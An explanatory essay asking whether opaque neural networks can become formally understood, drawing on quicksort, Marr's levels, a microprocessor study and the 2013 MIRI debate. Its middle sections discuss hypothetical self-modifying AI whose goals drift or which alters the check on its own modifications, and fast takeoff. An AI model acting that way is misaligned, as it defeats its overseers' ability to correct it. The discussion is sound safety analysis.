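# From heuristic to scientifically validated AI: can opaque systems become formally understood ones?

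## The claim and the words it uses

The transition from heuristic to scientifically validated AI is a proposed course of development in which engineers first build a working system without knowing why it works, and people come to understand its behaviour through later study. Most of the strongest AI systems today are at the first stage. They are neural networks, programs shaped by training on examples, and their builders cannot derive from the design what a finished network will do. Some researchers have called the whole practice alchemy. On a more hopeful view, a heuristic system becomes a formal one once people have studied its behaviour enough. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "formal" and "enough" mean.

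### Heuristic, formal, validated, opaque

In older AI research, a heuristic was a rule of thumb that suggested which actions were worth trying and which to avoid. Mathematicians use the word for an argument that makes a statement plausible without proving it. By extension, a heuristic system is one that people built and keep because it works in practice, although they have not derived why or when it works.

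A formal system, as the term is used here, is one whose relevant properties can be proved from its description and stated assumptions. (In logic, the term means a set of axioms and rules of inference.) A property is a statement about what the system does over a whole class of inputs, such as "never exceeds this speed limit". A specification is a precise statement of the property the system must have, and formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a machine, that the system meets its specification.

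The word "formal" is useful only for proofs that people or their machines can complete. Without that limit, one could call every computer program formal, since its code fixes everything it does. For example, a network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, about 10^236. A checker with unlimited time could run them all to determine how the network treats each one, but no such checker will ever exist.

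A system is scientifically validated when controlled tests show that it performs as claimed under stated conditions, even if no one can explain why. Validation therefore does not turn a heuristic system into a formal one, and it no longer applies when the conditions change. Engineers call a difference between test inputs and real-world inputs a distribution shift.

An opaque system is one whose parts people can inspect but whose behaviour they cannot derive or explain from those parts. A neural network is opaque in this sense, even though its owner can inspect every part of it. The network is a long calculation by simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the outcome to the next layer. Engineers choose the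 layout, the training examples and the measure of error, but training sets the weights, of which a large network has billions. Training starts with random weights, runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples.

The gap between knowing a system's rules and knowing its behaviour also exists outside AI. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram treats it as a general limit on science, which he calls computational irreducibility. Even a researcher who has found a system's exact rules and written them as a program may have no quicker way to learn what the system will do than to run the rules step by step.

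*Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a common view of the disadvantages of opacity. Black-box testing, which judges a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs, gives some confidence. People can check a system in more ways if they can inspect its design, but many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect. The post adds that a program of 200 logical rules may be easy to follow, while one of 100,000 may not. One commenter proposed defining transparency as the ability to write down valid proofs of how a system behaves. By that definition, a trained network is a black box unless the training tool also produces a formal model of the network's behaviour. But the definition also excludes the many engineered systems that people understand well yet can prove little about.

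### Testing and proof in a sorting program

The same discussion illustrates the difference between testing and proof with quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. The program picks one item, called the pivot, compares every other item with it, and separates the smaller items from the larger ones. It then repeats this on each part until there is nothing left to split.

Suppose that the program always takes the first item as pivot, and let T(n) be the average number of comparisons for a shuffled list of n different items. The first split costs n − 1 comparisons. The pivot is equally likely to be the smallest item, the largest or anything between, so

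T(n) = (n − 1) + (2/n) × [T(0) + T(1) + … + T(n − 1)].

The University of Auckland's lecture notes on the method, *CS220 Lecture10*, solve an equation of this kind by dividing through by n + 1. Most terms then cancel, leaving a harmonic number, H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With n − 1 comparisons per split, the exact answer is T(n) = 2(n + 1)H(n) − 4n. For 1,000 items, H(n) is about 7.485 and the average is about 11,000 comparisons.

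Course slides from Portland State University cover the case of a list that is already in ascending order. The first item is then the smallest, so the split puts every other item on one side, and the next round starts with a list only one item shorter. Sorting 1,000 items this way takes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons, about 45 times the average.

The commenter who raised the example imagined a programmer who times quicksort on 1,000 large random lists, finds it fast every time and releases it. An attacker then reads the code, constructs a "killer input" and brings the system down. The random tests had almost no chance of catching this. The chance that a shuffle of 1,000 different items comes out sorted is one in 1,000!, which has 2,568 digits, and other orders that do comparable damage are also too rare to turn up. Someone who reads the program and asks which pivot would be worst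 would find the problem within a minute.

Another participant called the example unfair because black-box tests need not be random, and a serious tester would try a sorted list early on. That is true, and nearly sorted lists are common in practice, according to the University of Auckland notes. But testers know to try a sorted list because other people have already analysed quicksort. The same participant also conceded that nobody has any idea how to black-box-test a system that is abstract, novel and complex, and a large neural network fits that description.

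Two further points also apply to AI. First, the average case (typical behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs) and the worst case (behaviour on the least favourable input) are different properties, and good evidence about one can be worthless for the other. Second, a proof covers only the property it is about. Quicksort always returns a correctly sorted list, however long it takes, so a proof that its output is correct would have missed the slowdown, just as the random tests did.

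### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that study turns heuristic systems into formal ones can mean at least three things, and quicksort happens to satisfy all of them.

In its weakest form, the claim is that studying a system can show how often it will have a given property on inputs of a stated kind, with an accurate margin of error. Formally, for inputs drawn from a distribution D, the probability that the property fails is at most some small number ε. For example, timing quicksort on shuffled lists supports predictions about its speed on other shuffled lists, but not on lists produced in some other way.

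A stronger version of the claim is that people will have an explanation, meaning an account of the inner workings that lets them tell why the property holds and what would make it stop holding. Quicksort, for example, slows down when each pivot is the smallest or largest value left, because each step then removes only the pivot from the problem. Anyone who understands this can predict, without testing, that a sorted list will be slow if the pivot is always the first or last element.

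The strongest version of the claim is that we can prove a property holds for every input in a class X. For example, quicksort never needs more than 499,500 comparisons to sort a list of 1,000 items. Such a bound can exist even where Wolfram's limit applies, because a person may be unable to predict the exact count for a given list without running the program and still be certain that it does not exceed the bound.

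These are separate achievements, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a computer can prove a property by checking an enormous number of cases without helping anyone understand why it holds, and an explanation can be correct but too imprecise to prove anything.

The strongest version of the claim is that enough study of any working system will lead to proofs about it. It is hard to find an author who states this outright, and neither side held it in the best-known early dispute over heuristic and formal AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted proofs, but he wanted the system designed from the start to allow them. His critics doubted that a proof would still hold once the theory was turned into working code.

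The word "enough" makes every version of the claim hard to test, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that the study has not gone far enough. The claim becomes testable only when somebody names the system, the property and the kind of study, and limits the time or effort. It also matters what becomes formal. Analysing quicksort changes people's knowledge of it but not its code. If the programmers respond to the analysis by taking the middle item as pivot, which the Auckland notes call more reasonable, sorted lists become fast to sort, though some other order is still as bad as before. The programmers now understand a different program from the one that worried them. Much of what passes for a heuristic system becoming formal may be this kind of replacement.

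### Fox, Sotala and Yudkowsky in 2013

Writers on AI safety contrasted "heuristic" with "formal" AI before neural networks came to dominate the field. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Fox and Sotala criticised the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As they described it, the institute planned to develop a complete theory of "Friendly" AI, which would reliably act on human values. It would then use that theory to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, before anyone else built one without such a theory.

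Fox and Sotala expected a team willing to combine imperfect techniques, with no safety requirement to slow it down, to finish before anyone following the plan. They also doubted that the finished system would be as formal as the theory behind it. They compared it to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that researchers have managed to run only in toy versions. Any real system would need similar compromises, and the proof of its safety might contain a mistake. For either reason, people would want protections suited to heuristic systems, even for a system that began as pure theory.

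Fox and Sotala preferred a strategy that promised only 40% safety but had a 40% chance of success over one with a 10% chance of achieving full safety. Multiplying the chance of success by the safety promised gives 0.10 × 1.00 = 10% for the formal route and 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% for the heuristic one. Nobody had measured any of these figures, and the ranking is sensitive to them. If the heuristic measures promised 25% safety instead of 40%, the two routes would tie. Fox and Sotala still wanted both kinds of work to go on in parallel. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24%.

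Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in the comments that the 40% was an illusion. He had seen many ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance of working, and he was confident that the true chance was zero. He was worried about an AI that rewrites its own code, perhaps a billion times, with some chance of changing its goals each time, and he denied that he was asking for perfect safety. If those chances are independent, the risk accumulates, and a designer content with "heuristic" safety would never look closely enough to notice.

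### Failure that accumulates

Let p be the chance that one self-modification corrupts the goals, and n the number of modifications. The chance of getting through all of them unharmed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one corruption is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of a billion modifications has an independent one in a billion chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. At one in a million per modification, the chance of no failures is below one in 10^434. At one in a hundred billion, the chance of at least one failure is only about 1%. Yudkowsky therefore overstated the point when he wrote that any independent probability would add up to roughly 1 over a billion modifications. But showing by trials alone that the probability is small enough would take billions of runs without a failure.

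His alternative was proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post from the same year introducing research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, he argued that a theorem is as strong as its axioms. If the axioms are true, a billion proved steps add no significant risk. Everything may fail if an axiom is false, but that is a single risk that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which approve building successors very similar to themselves, goals included, and ran into what they called the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, a consistent logical system of the usual kind cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that reasons in such a system has difficulty justifying trust in a successor that reasons the same way. They found partial ways around this for agents that use logic but left the problem open for agents that use probabilities.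 The post itself describes the work as very far from how a realistic AI would operate. In *Understanding Trust*, a later work in the same line of research, Demski still finds that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice. Proof might stop the risk from accumulating, but nobody has shown how to supply such proofs for a realistic machine.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. One commenter in the 2013 thread pointed out that the procedure a system uses to rewrite itself either has a flaw or does not. If it has a flaw with probability f, and a flawed procedure ruins the system's goals with probability r at each modification, the chance of ruin within n modifications is f × [1 − (1 − r)^n], which can never exceed f. If f is 30%, the goals have at least a 70% chance of surviving any number of modifications.

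Clean steps would also be evidence. If f is 50% and r is one in ten, ten modifications without a failure lower the probability of a flaw to about 26%. The commenter saw that this evidence is weak for rare faults. If r is one in a million, ten clean steps leave the probability at almost 50%, and the flaw, if present, will almost certainly cause a failure within a billion steps. Treating failures as independent is a fair model of random accidents, such as a flipped bit in memory, but a poor model of a design mistake.

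The formula also holds p constant and treats every failure as permanent. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each modification, the total risk never reaches 2%. Another participant objected that a system's fourth or tenth version might repair the first version's mistakes. The reply in the thread was that a bug in the code that judges modifications could make bad changes look good, and that a system whose goals have drifted has no reason to restore the old ones. Much depends on whether the system can alter the check on its changes. Training a neural network is also a long chain of changes that nobody has proved safe, and it generally makes the network better at its task, but the measure of error is outside the network, which cannot alter it.

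The number n does not have to be a billion either. A cautious system might refuse to rewrite itself until it knew how to do so safely. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger from an AI with the wrong goals, and to give an improved AI the right goals. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, but allows that some systems might be able to improve themselves without being able to see the risk.

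Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the near-certain doom he drew from it. If each use of a safety measure carries a small, independent risk of irreversible failure, the measure will almost certainly fail after enough uses, but it may not if the failures share one cause or someone outside the system can undo them.

### The speed of takeoff

Sotala replied that the post had already granted most of this. If the first AGI improves itself to overwhelming power almost at once, heuristic protections are useless and only a formal design could help. The disagreement was over whether that would happen. A slow takeoff might give some people years to keep powerful but not yet superhuman heuristic systems from doing great harm while others finished a trustworthy design. Fox added that such systems could serve as test beds, and perhaps as research assistants.

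One participant held that a gradual rise to power would end in the same place as a sudden one. On this view, badly understood systems would not help with the theory, however long they stayed weak, because nobody can debug a program without an accurate idea of what it should do. A cryptography researcher in the thread broadly sided with Yudkowsky but recalled a failure on the formal side, a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

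The two camps held similar views on one factual question. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant explaining MIRI's choices guessed that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms, quite unlike anything people would design with safety in mind from the start. The guess has held up well, since trained networks lead the field and nobody has derived a comparable system from a theory of safety. Any formal understanding of these machines will therefore have to come from studying systems that already exist.

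## What it takes to understand a system's properties

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to label chest scans as "tumour" or "no tumour", and the network labels 95% of them correctly. The hospital's engineers can print out every weight, but the printout does not show how the network arrives at its labels, or whether it will keep working when the hospital buys a new scanner. Knowing how the network works would help them predict the new scanner's effect. They could also run a long enough trial to find out whether the network works with the new scanner, but they would not learn how it produces its labels.

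### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, thought that people need several descriptions at once to understand such a system. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he listed four for the brain and called them nearly independent. Researchers now usually use three. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it follows, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery that carries out that procedure.

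Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated the difference with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians define the transform without specifying how to calculate it. A digital computer can calculate it step by step with an algorithm called the fast Fourier transform, and a system of lenses can calculate it all at once with light, but the same theory covers both. Marr added that such a theory only has to be found once. The hospital, by contrast, has to measure its 95% again for every new network.

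The engineers know the scan network's implementation completely. At the computational level, they know only the training goal, which was to minimise labelling errors. Marr would hardly have counted that as a theory. He wrote that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but poorly describes the problem a chess player has to solve. A theory of the scans would specify which features of an image distinguish a tumour from healthy tissue, and why.

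The engineers know least about the algorithmic level. The network may measure the outline of a lump, or it may respond to a faint mark that the scanner in the cancer ward leaves on its images. Either way, it could label 95 images in 100 correctly, but a network that relied on the mark would fail as soon as the hospital replaced that scanner.

### Problems that may have no simple theory

Marr said a problem has a Type 1 theory if people can state clearly what to compute and why, separately from any algorithm. He saw no reason why every problem should have one. A problem has what he called a Type 2 theory when many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description".

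His candidate was protein folding. A protein is a long molecular chain that folds into a particular shape. At any moment only a few of the forces on the chain are decisive, and a different few may be decisive a moment later. A simplified theory has to leave out some forces, so it will fail if most forces are crucial at some stage. The most promising studies in 1977 simulated the chain in detail until its shape settled. The neural network AlphaFold now predicts the final shapes of many proteins well, but it has not supplied a simple theory of folding either.

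If the scan network is a Type 2 system, it is a counterexample to the strongest claim, that enough study of any working system leads to proofs about it. Study usually helps by replacing a long description with a shorter one that still answers the question, as when the analysis of quicksort replaces a huge number of possible lists with one argument about pivots. A Type 2 system has no shorter description. As with Wolfram's limit, people might have to run the network's whole calculation to learn how it labels a given scan, and a proof about all scans might have to check each one.

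Even a Type 2 system can have provable properties, because some properties don't depend on the interaction. For example, if the last line of the program replaces any score above 1 with 1, the program never outputs a score above 1, whatever the earlier layers do. But the hospital cares about properties like "never misses a tumour wider than three centimetres", which depend on nearly everything the network does.

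However, nobody can be sure that a given system is of Type 2, because, as Marr pointed out, failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. He also thought that problems lie on a spectrum between the two types. Most AI programs of his day amounted to Type 2 theories, and he worried that they hid the important decisions under the many small ones that every programmer has to make. A simple theory might exist but be lost in the detail. People who expect neural networks to become formal systems are in effect assuming that such a theory is hidden in the weights.

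A simple theory can also predict well and be wrong about the mechanism. Marr's example was the vision researcher Béla Julesz's rule that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in overall brightness statistics or in how the brightness of pairs of points is related. The rule fitted much of the data, but Julesz found textures that differ in this way and still look the same. Marr suspected that people tell textures apart through a messy collection of processes for grouping lines and edges, and that the rule only approximated their combined effect. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, unless the predictions include cases where rival explanations disagree.

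### Opacity to whom, and of what

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything relevant to whether its result should be believed. The process is essentially opaque if human limits mean the person could never know all of this. For example, if labelling one scan takes a billion multiplications, a person checking one per second would need about 32 years to check them all. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency because people cannot overcome such limits.

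Under his definition, the opacity of a process depends on the person and what they know at the time, so it can decrease as people study the process. Heuristic systems can become formal ones only if the opacity of neural networks is not essential, or at least if people can do without the details they will never check. For example, the proof about quicksort's worst case holds even though nobody checks every comparison the algorithm makes.

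Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three kinds. People may know the algorithm as a whole, how programmers implemented it in code, or what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data. The hospital's engineers can read the code, which may be only a few hundred lines long. They can also investigate a single run, and might find that the software loaded one patient's scan upside down. They know the algorithm that trained the network, but they do not know the procedure that training produced, which is in the weights, not the code.

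Some philosophers would treat the network as an instrument and use its results without asking how it works. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends a related theory of knowledge, on which reliability can justify trust in an algorithm. Creel finds the instrumental attitude unsatisfying and prefers partial transparency, of whichever kind suits the task. A record of the run is enough for the upside-down scan, but the engineers need the algorithm to predict what a new scanner will do.

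### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

A complete record of a machine's parts and everything they do may not reveal its algorithm. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a machine that engineers already understood. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I and an Atari games console, as neuroscientists study a brain.

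Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between all 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, using the games as stand-ins for three behaviours of an animal. Nobody played, so the chip only started the games up. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire.

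They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it as undergraduates. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to an arithmetic unit that adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring with a program that groups nerve cells by their connections. The program sorted some of the transistors into several "types". A few of these groups corresponded to real roles, such as holding a value in storage. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not help explain how it computes.

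Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, which neuroscientists use to learn what a part of the brain does by seeing which abilities are lost when it is damaged. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while damage to any one of 1,565 others had no effect. A further 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor belongs to some simple circuit, such as an adder, and a game fails if it needs the damaged circuit while starting up. Someone who did not know the design might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

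The correlations were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve cell's "spike" and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly connected with how bright a dot should be.

They also compared 64 transistors with one another during Space Invaders. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, yet a model that assumed the transistors switch independently failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together. To see how this can happen, suppose we toss two coins and write down 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The digit is independent of each coin alone, but the two coins together determine it. The last digit of a sum of two binary digits follows the same rule, so a chip with many adders contains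 many relationships that comparing pairs will not find.

Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording used the averages to look for influences between regions with Granger causality, which treats X as a cause of Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves predictions of Y. The analysis correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. When the chip ran Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When it ran Donkey Kong, the analysis indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

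Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Some of the six matched the chip's clock, and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but neither explains how the chip processes information.

More data of the same kind would not have helped, since the recordings already covered everything. The effects of damage were hard to interpret partly because a game uses many functions at once. The methods also treated the transistors singly, in pairs or as simple sums, although the chip's design is hierarchical. Above all, nobody was looking for anything in particular; Jonas and Kording thought they could have searched for adders if they had had a theory that predicted them. They also suggested controlling exactly which instructions the chip was executing,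 and developing methods for detecting hierarchy or comparing several processors. They concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches then in use.

The experiment also shows that it is possible to predict a system's behavior without being able to explain it. Anyone with the wiring map can run the simulation and predict everything the chip will do, without knowing what an adder is. The hospital is in the same position, because its copy of the network simulates the original perfectly.

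### Whether the test was fair

Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop in 2015. Some of the audience said they had had the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and change whenever they learn. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team of engineers designed the chip to exact specifications.

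Most of these differences make the chip easier to study, as Jonas and Kording argued. It is small and behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can reach every part of it. Jonas considered the brain's ability to recover from damage the biggest problem for lesion studies of complex animals, and the chip cannot recover. There is little reason to trust a method on the brain if it fails on the chip.

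Sejnowski's remark that in the brain "the software is the hardware" is harder to answer. The chip runs whatever program is in memory, so the instructions specific to Donkey Kong are stored there. Jonas and Kording damaged only transistors, so they could not have found anything specific to Donkey Kong in them. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so damaging the weights damages the program itself. Lesions may therefore be more informative in a trained network than in the chip.

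Some critics also questioned the choice of methods. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a public question session with Jonas and Kording, Jonas recalled hearing that the paper had only shown him to be a bad experimentalist. He added that many colleagues accepted his criticism of every method except the one they used themselves. Their response does not show that the methods were tested fairly. Jonas and Kording described their work as a check on the "naïve use" of standard tools, the kind that graduate students learn, and granted that newer ones might provide some further insight. They ran only the games on the chip, arguing that biologists cannot load a simple program into an animal. They agreed that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

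They made the task easier by choosing six underlying signals, the number that gave the most interpretable results. They could also pick out the matches with known signals because they already had the answers, which a researcher studying an unknown machine would not have.

The experiment was thus a fair test of common practice in neuroscience, but it is weak evidence about what people could discover with full control of the machine. Researchers who take trained networks apart have that control because they can choose any input, change any weight and run the network again. Unlike Jonas and Kording, however, they generally have no correct answer to compare their findings with. The same difficulty arises in other sciences with plenty of data. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on single cells, compares the study of how genes switch one another on and off to the microprocessor experiment,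 and expresses doubt that scientists will be able to model whole networks of genes explicitly.

### Transparency and scale

Engineers could also avoid the problem by choosing systems that are easier to understand. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, compared the main families of AI methods in the 2013 post *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. He judged logical systems the most transparent, because their programmers write each piece of knowledge as a statement with an exact meaning. He considered systems that learn from data generally less transparent, but made exceptions for decision trees, which are series of simple questions, and for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one fact depends on others. He described neural networks as close to black boxes, along with programs produced by evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes and keep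 the versions that perform best. Such programs often contain so much irrelevant code that it is nearly impossible to find the code that performs the task.

Muehlhauser doubted that this order would hold for larger systems. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes. But with 100,000 of each, the Bayesian network might be clearer, because one can at least query it for the probability of some fact.

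Rule-based systems become much harder to check as they grow. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and a reader who spent one second on each pair could check them all for conflicts in under six hours. A hundred thousand rules form about five billion pairs, which would take 158 years to check, and checking pairs would still miss the many conflicts that involve three or more rules. Size is also a problem for Bayesian networks. Muehlhauser noted that one with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily any clearer than a large neural network. In the forum discussion of *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a commenter similarly objected that asking a network about a fact only helps if some node means exactly what the person asking means, and if that person knows which node it is.

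He also doubted the categories themselves. Programmers can express the same model of the world as logical statements or as a Bayesian network, so either label may be a poor guide to how clear the system is. Some of the clarity may also come from the software people use to inspect the system. One commenter argued that readable code can even make a review worse, because names and comments suggest what each part is for and reviewers then stop testing it. Another replied that the point of transparency was to let a machine check proofs about the code, and that names and comments do not affect such a check.

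Even where proof is possible, engineers may have time to verify only part of a system. CICS, a large IBM program, was often cited as a success for formal methods, but its developers had applied them to only about a tenth of it, according to a 1995 account that Muehlhauser quoted. So a system made entirely of exact rules can still be heuristic if nobody has worked out what the rules do together.

### Three kinds of rigour

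AI developers have mostly chosen performance over transparency. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, Google DeepMind, 2026) explains how the field has advanced this way. Nguyen distinguishes conceptual rigour (clarity about terms and assumptions), epistemic rigour (which produces scientific knowledge) and operational rigour (which makes systems perform reliably in practice). In aircraft engineering, tests confirm that a machine behaves as a well-understood theory requires. AI often has no such theory, and operational rigour "substitutes for it".

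Epistemic rigour in turn has three parts. Results should be reproducible, so that a second team training the same kind of scan network also gets about 95 labels in 100 right. They should be predictable, so that the engineers can forecast how the network will do on a new scanner before they try it. And they should be explainable. Neural networks have an advantage over most objects of science here because they consist entirely of mathematics and code, so the equations that define a network describe it exactly, whereas a physicist's equations may describe the material world inaccurately. Nguyen therefore attributes the difficulty of predicting networks to how hard they are to understand, not to a mismatch between theory and reality.

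Nguyen also asks why people call deep learning alchemy when medicine, too, often works without a full account of its mechanisms. One answer is that a doctor can usually tell whether a question concerns a cell or an organ. If the scan network makes a mistake, researchers may not know whether to examine single units, the connections between layers, the training examples or how training adjusted the weights. The quantities inside the network also have no obvious meaning, unlike the mass of an electron.

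Two of Nguyen's observations give reason to doubt that understanding will come with time. First, developers can improve a network by training it directly on the measure they care about or by making it larger, so they have less need to understand it than engineers in other fields have had. Second, each new generation of systems brings abilities and failures to explain before researchers have finished studying the previous one. Researchers may stop studying a system before they understand it because people no longer use it.

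Nguyen allows that a network's computation may have no short description, which would make the network a Type 2 system in Marr's sense. Nguyen suggests that science may then need standards of explanation that demand less interpretability. Relaxing the standards could be sensible, but it would also make the claim about heuristic systems easier to satisfy. Under loose enough standards, every system that has been studied for long enough would count as explained.

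### A checklist for claims of understanding

To keep the standard fixed, it helps to ask for four things whenever somebody claims to understand a system.

1. A stated property. "The network is safe" is too vague to check. "The network never labels a scan 'no tumour' if it shows a tumour wider than three centimetres" is precise enough.
2. A stated range of inputs, such as chest scans of adults from two named models of scanner.
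3. A mechanism or a derivation. A mechanism is an account of which steps inside the network produce the property, and a derivation is a proof that the property follows from the network's description.
4. A prediction that could fail. If the network really measures the outline of a lump, then blurring the outline should change its labels, and erasing the scanner's mark should not.

Validation needs everything on the list except the mechanism or derivation. An explanation also needs a mechanism, and a formal result needs a derivation that covers every input in the stated range. A proof should still lead to predictions that could fail, because the real scans may not satisfy its assumptions.

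The lesion experiment on the microprocessor meets part of this standard. The property is clear (a game does not draw its first picture if a certain transistor is stuck in the on state), and so is the range of three games. But the experiment doesn't identify a mechanism. Anyone who concluded from it that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong would have to predict that those transistors matter to no other game, and Jonas and Kording thought their findings were unlikely to carry over to other games.

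Stating a property is harder for systems with a less definite task. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (Mao and Hong, 2025) argues that for most real-world inputs to such systems, nobody can define the expected output in advance. A scan either shows a tumour or does not, but a question about how to fix a broken lamp has many good answers. A narrower requirement is still possible, such as always telling the user to unplug the lamp first. This is easy to test, but an answer can meet the requirement and still be bad advice.

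## Precedents from technology, medicine and cryptography

People often cite history as a reason to expect a theory of neural networks. Engineers built working telescopes, steam engines and aeroplanes before scientists explained how they worked. If that is the usual order, today's systems are opaque only because they are new. The argument became well known through a public quarrel in December 2017.

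### The alchemy dispute

In 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi called machine learning alchemy in a speech accepting a shared prize for an older paper at NIPS, a leading AI conference. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered medicines and ways to make glass and metals. But they also thought they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories. Rahimi was concerned that machine learning had begun to influence health care and elections, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

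Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that engineering artefacts have "almost always preceded" the theory behind them. He listed the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. In his view, Rahimi might as well have criticised James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded its theory.

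LeCun also cited a precedent from his own field. Training a neural network reduces its error step by step, but nobody could guarantee that it wouldn't get stuck at a poor solution. By his account, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, and turned to "convex" methods, which don't have this problem. He compared these researchers to people who look for their lost keys under a street light because they can see better there.

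Rahimi answered within hours that he was asking only for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea but doubted that there would ever be simple theorems about neural networks, comparing the problem to the motion of three bodies under gravity, for which nobody has a general formula. This doubt fits poorly with his list of precedents, which suggests that a theory will arrive in time. The blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) complained that LeCun had argued against points Rahimi never made, which seems fair, since Rahimi had not asked anyone to stop using neural networks. Rahimi's later proposals were modest. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes two: removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its results.

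LeCun gave a more careful version of his argument in an abstract for *Deep Learning* (2019), a one-day workshop at the Institute for Advanced Study. He now said only that aerodynamics "largely" followed the aeroplane. He considered trial and error legitimate but inefficient, and saw the task as developing an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning. He added that general theories have limited practical implications. The history of the steam engine supports this last point, perhaps more strongly than he intended.

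### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of mines in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) points out that heating and condensing the steam in the same chamber was expensive and dangerous. In 1765 Watt realised that each stroke wasted most of its steam on reheating the cold cylinder, so he moved the condensing to a separate vessel. Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) put thermodynamics into roughly its modern form around 1850, after engineers had used steam for almost 140 years.

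Carnot asked how much work any engine could get out of a given amount of heat. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives off heat at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

η = 1 − T₂/T₁.

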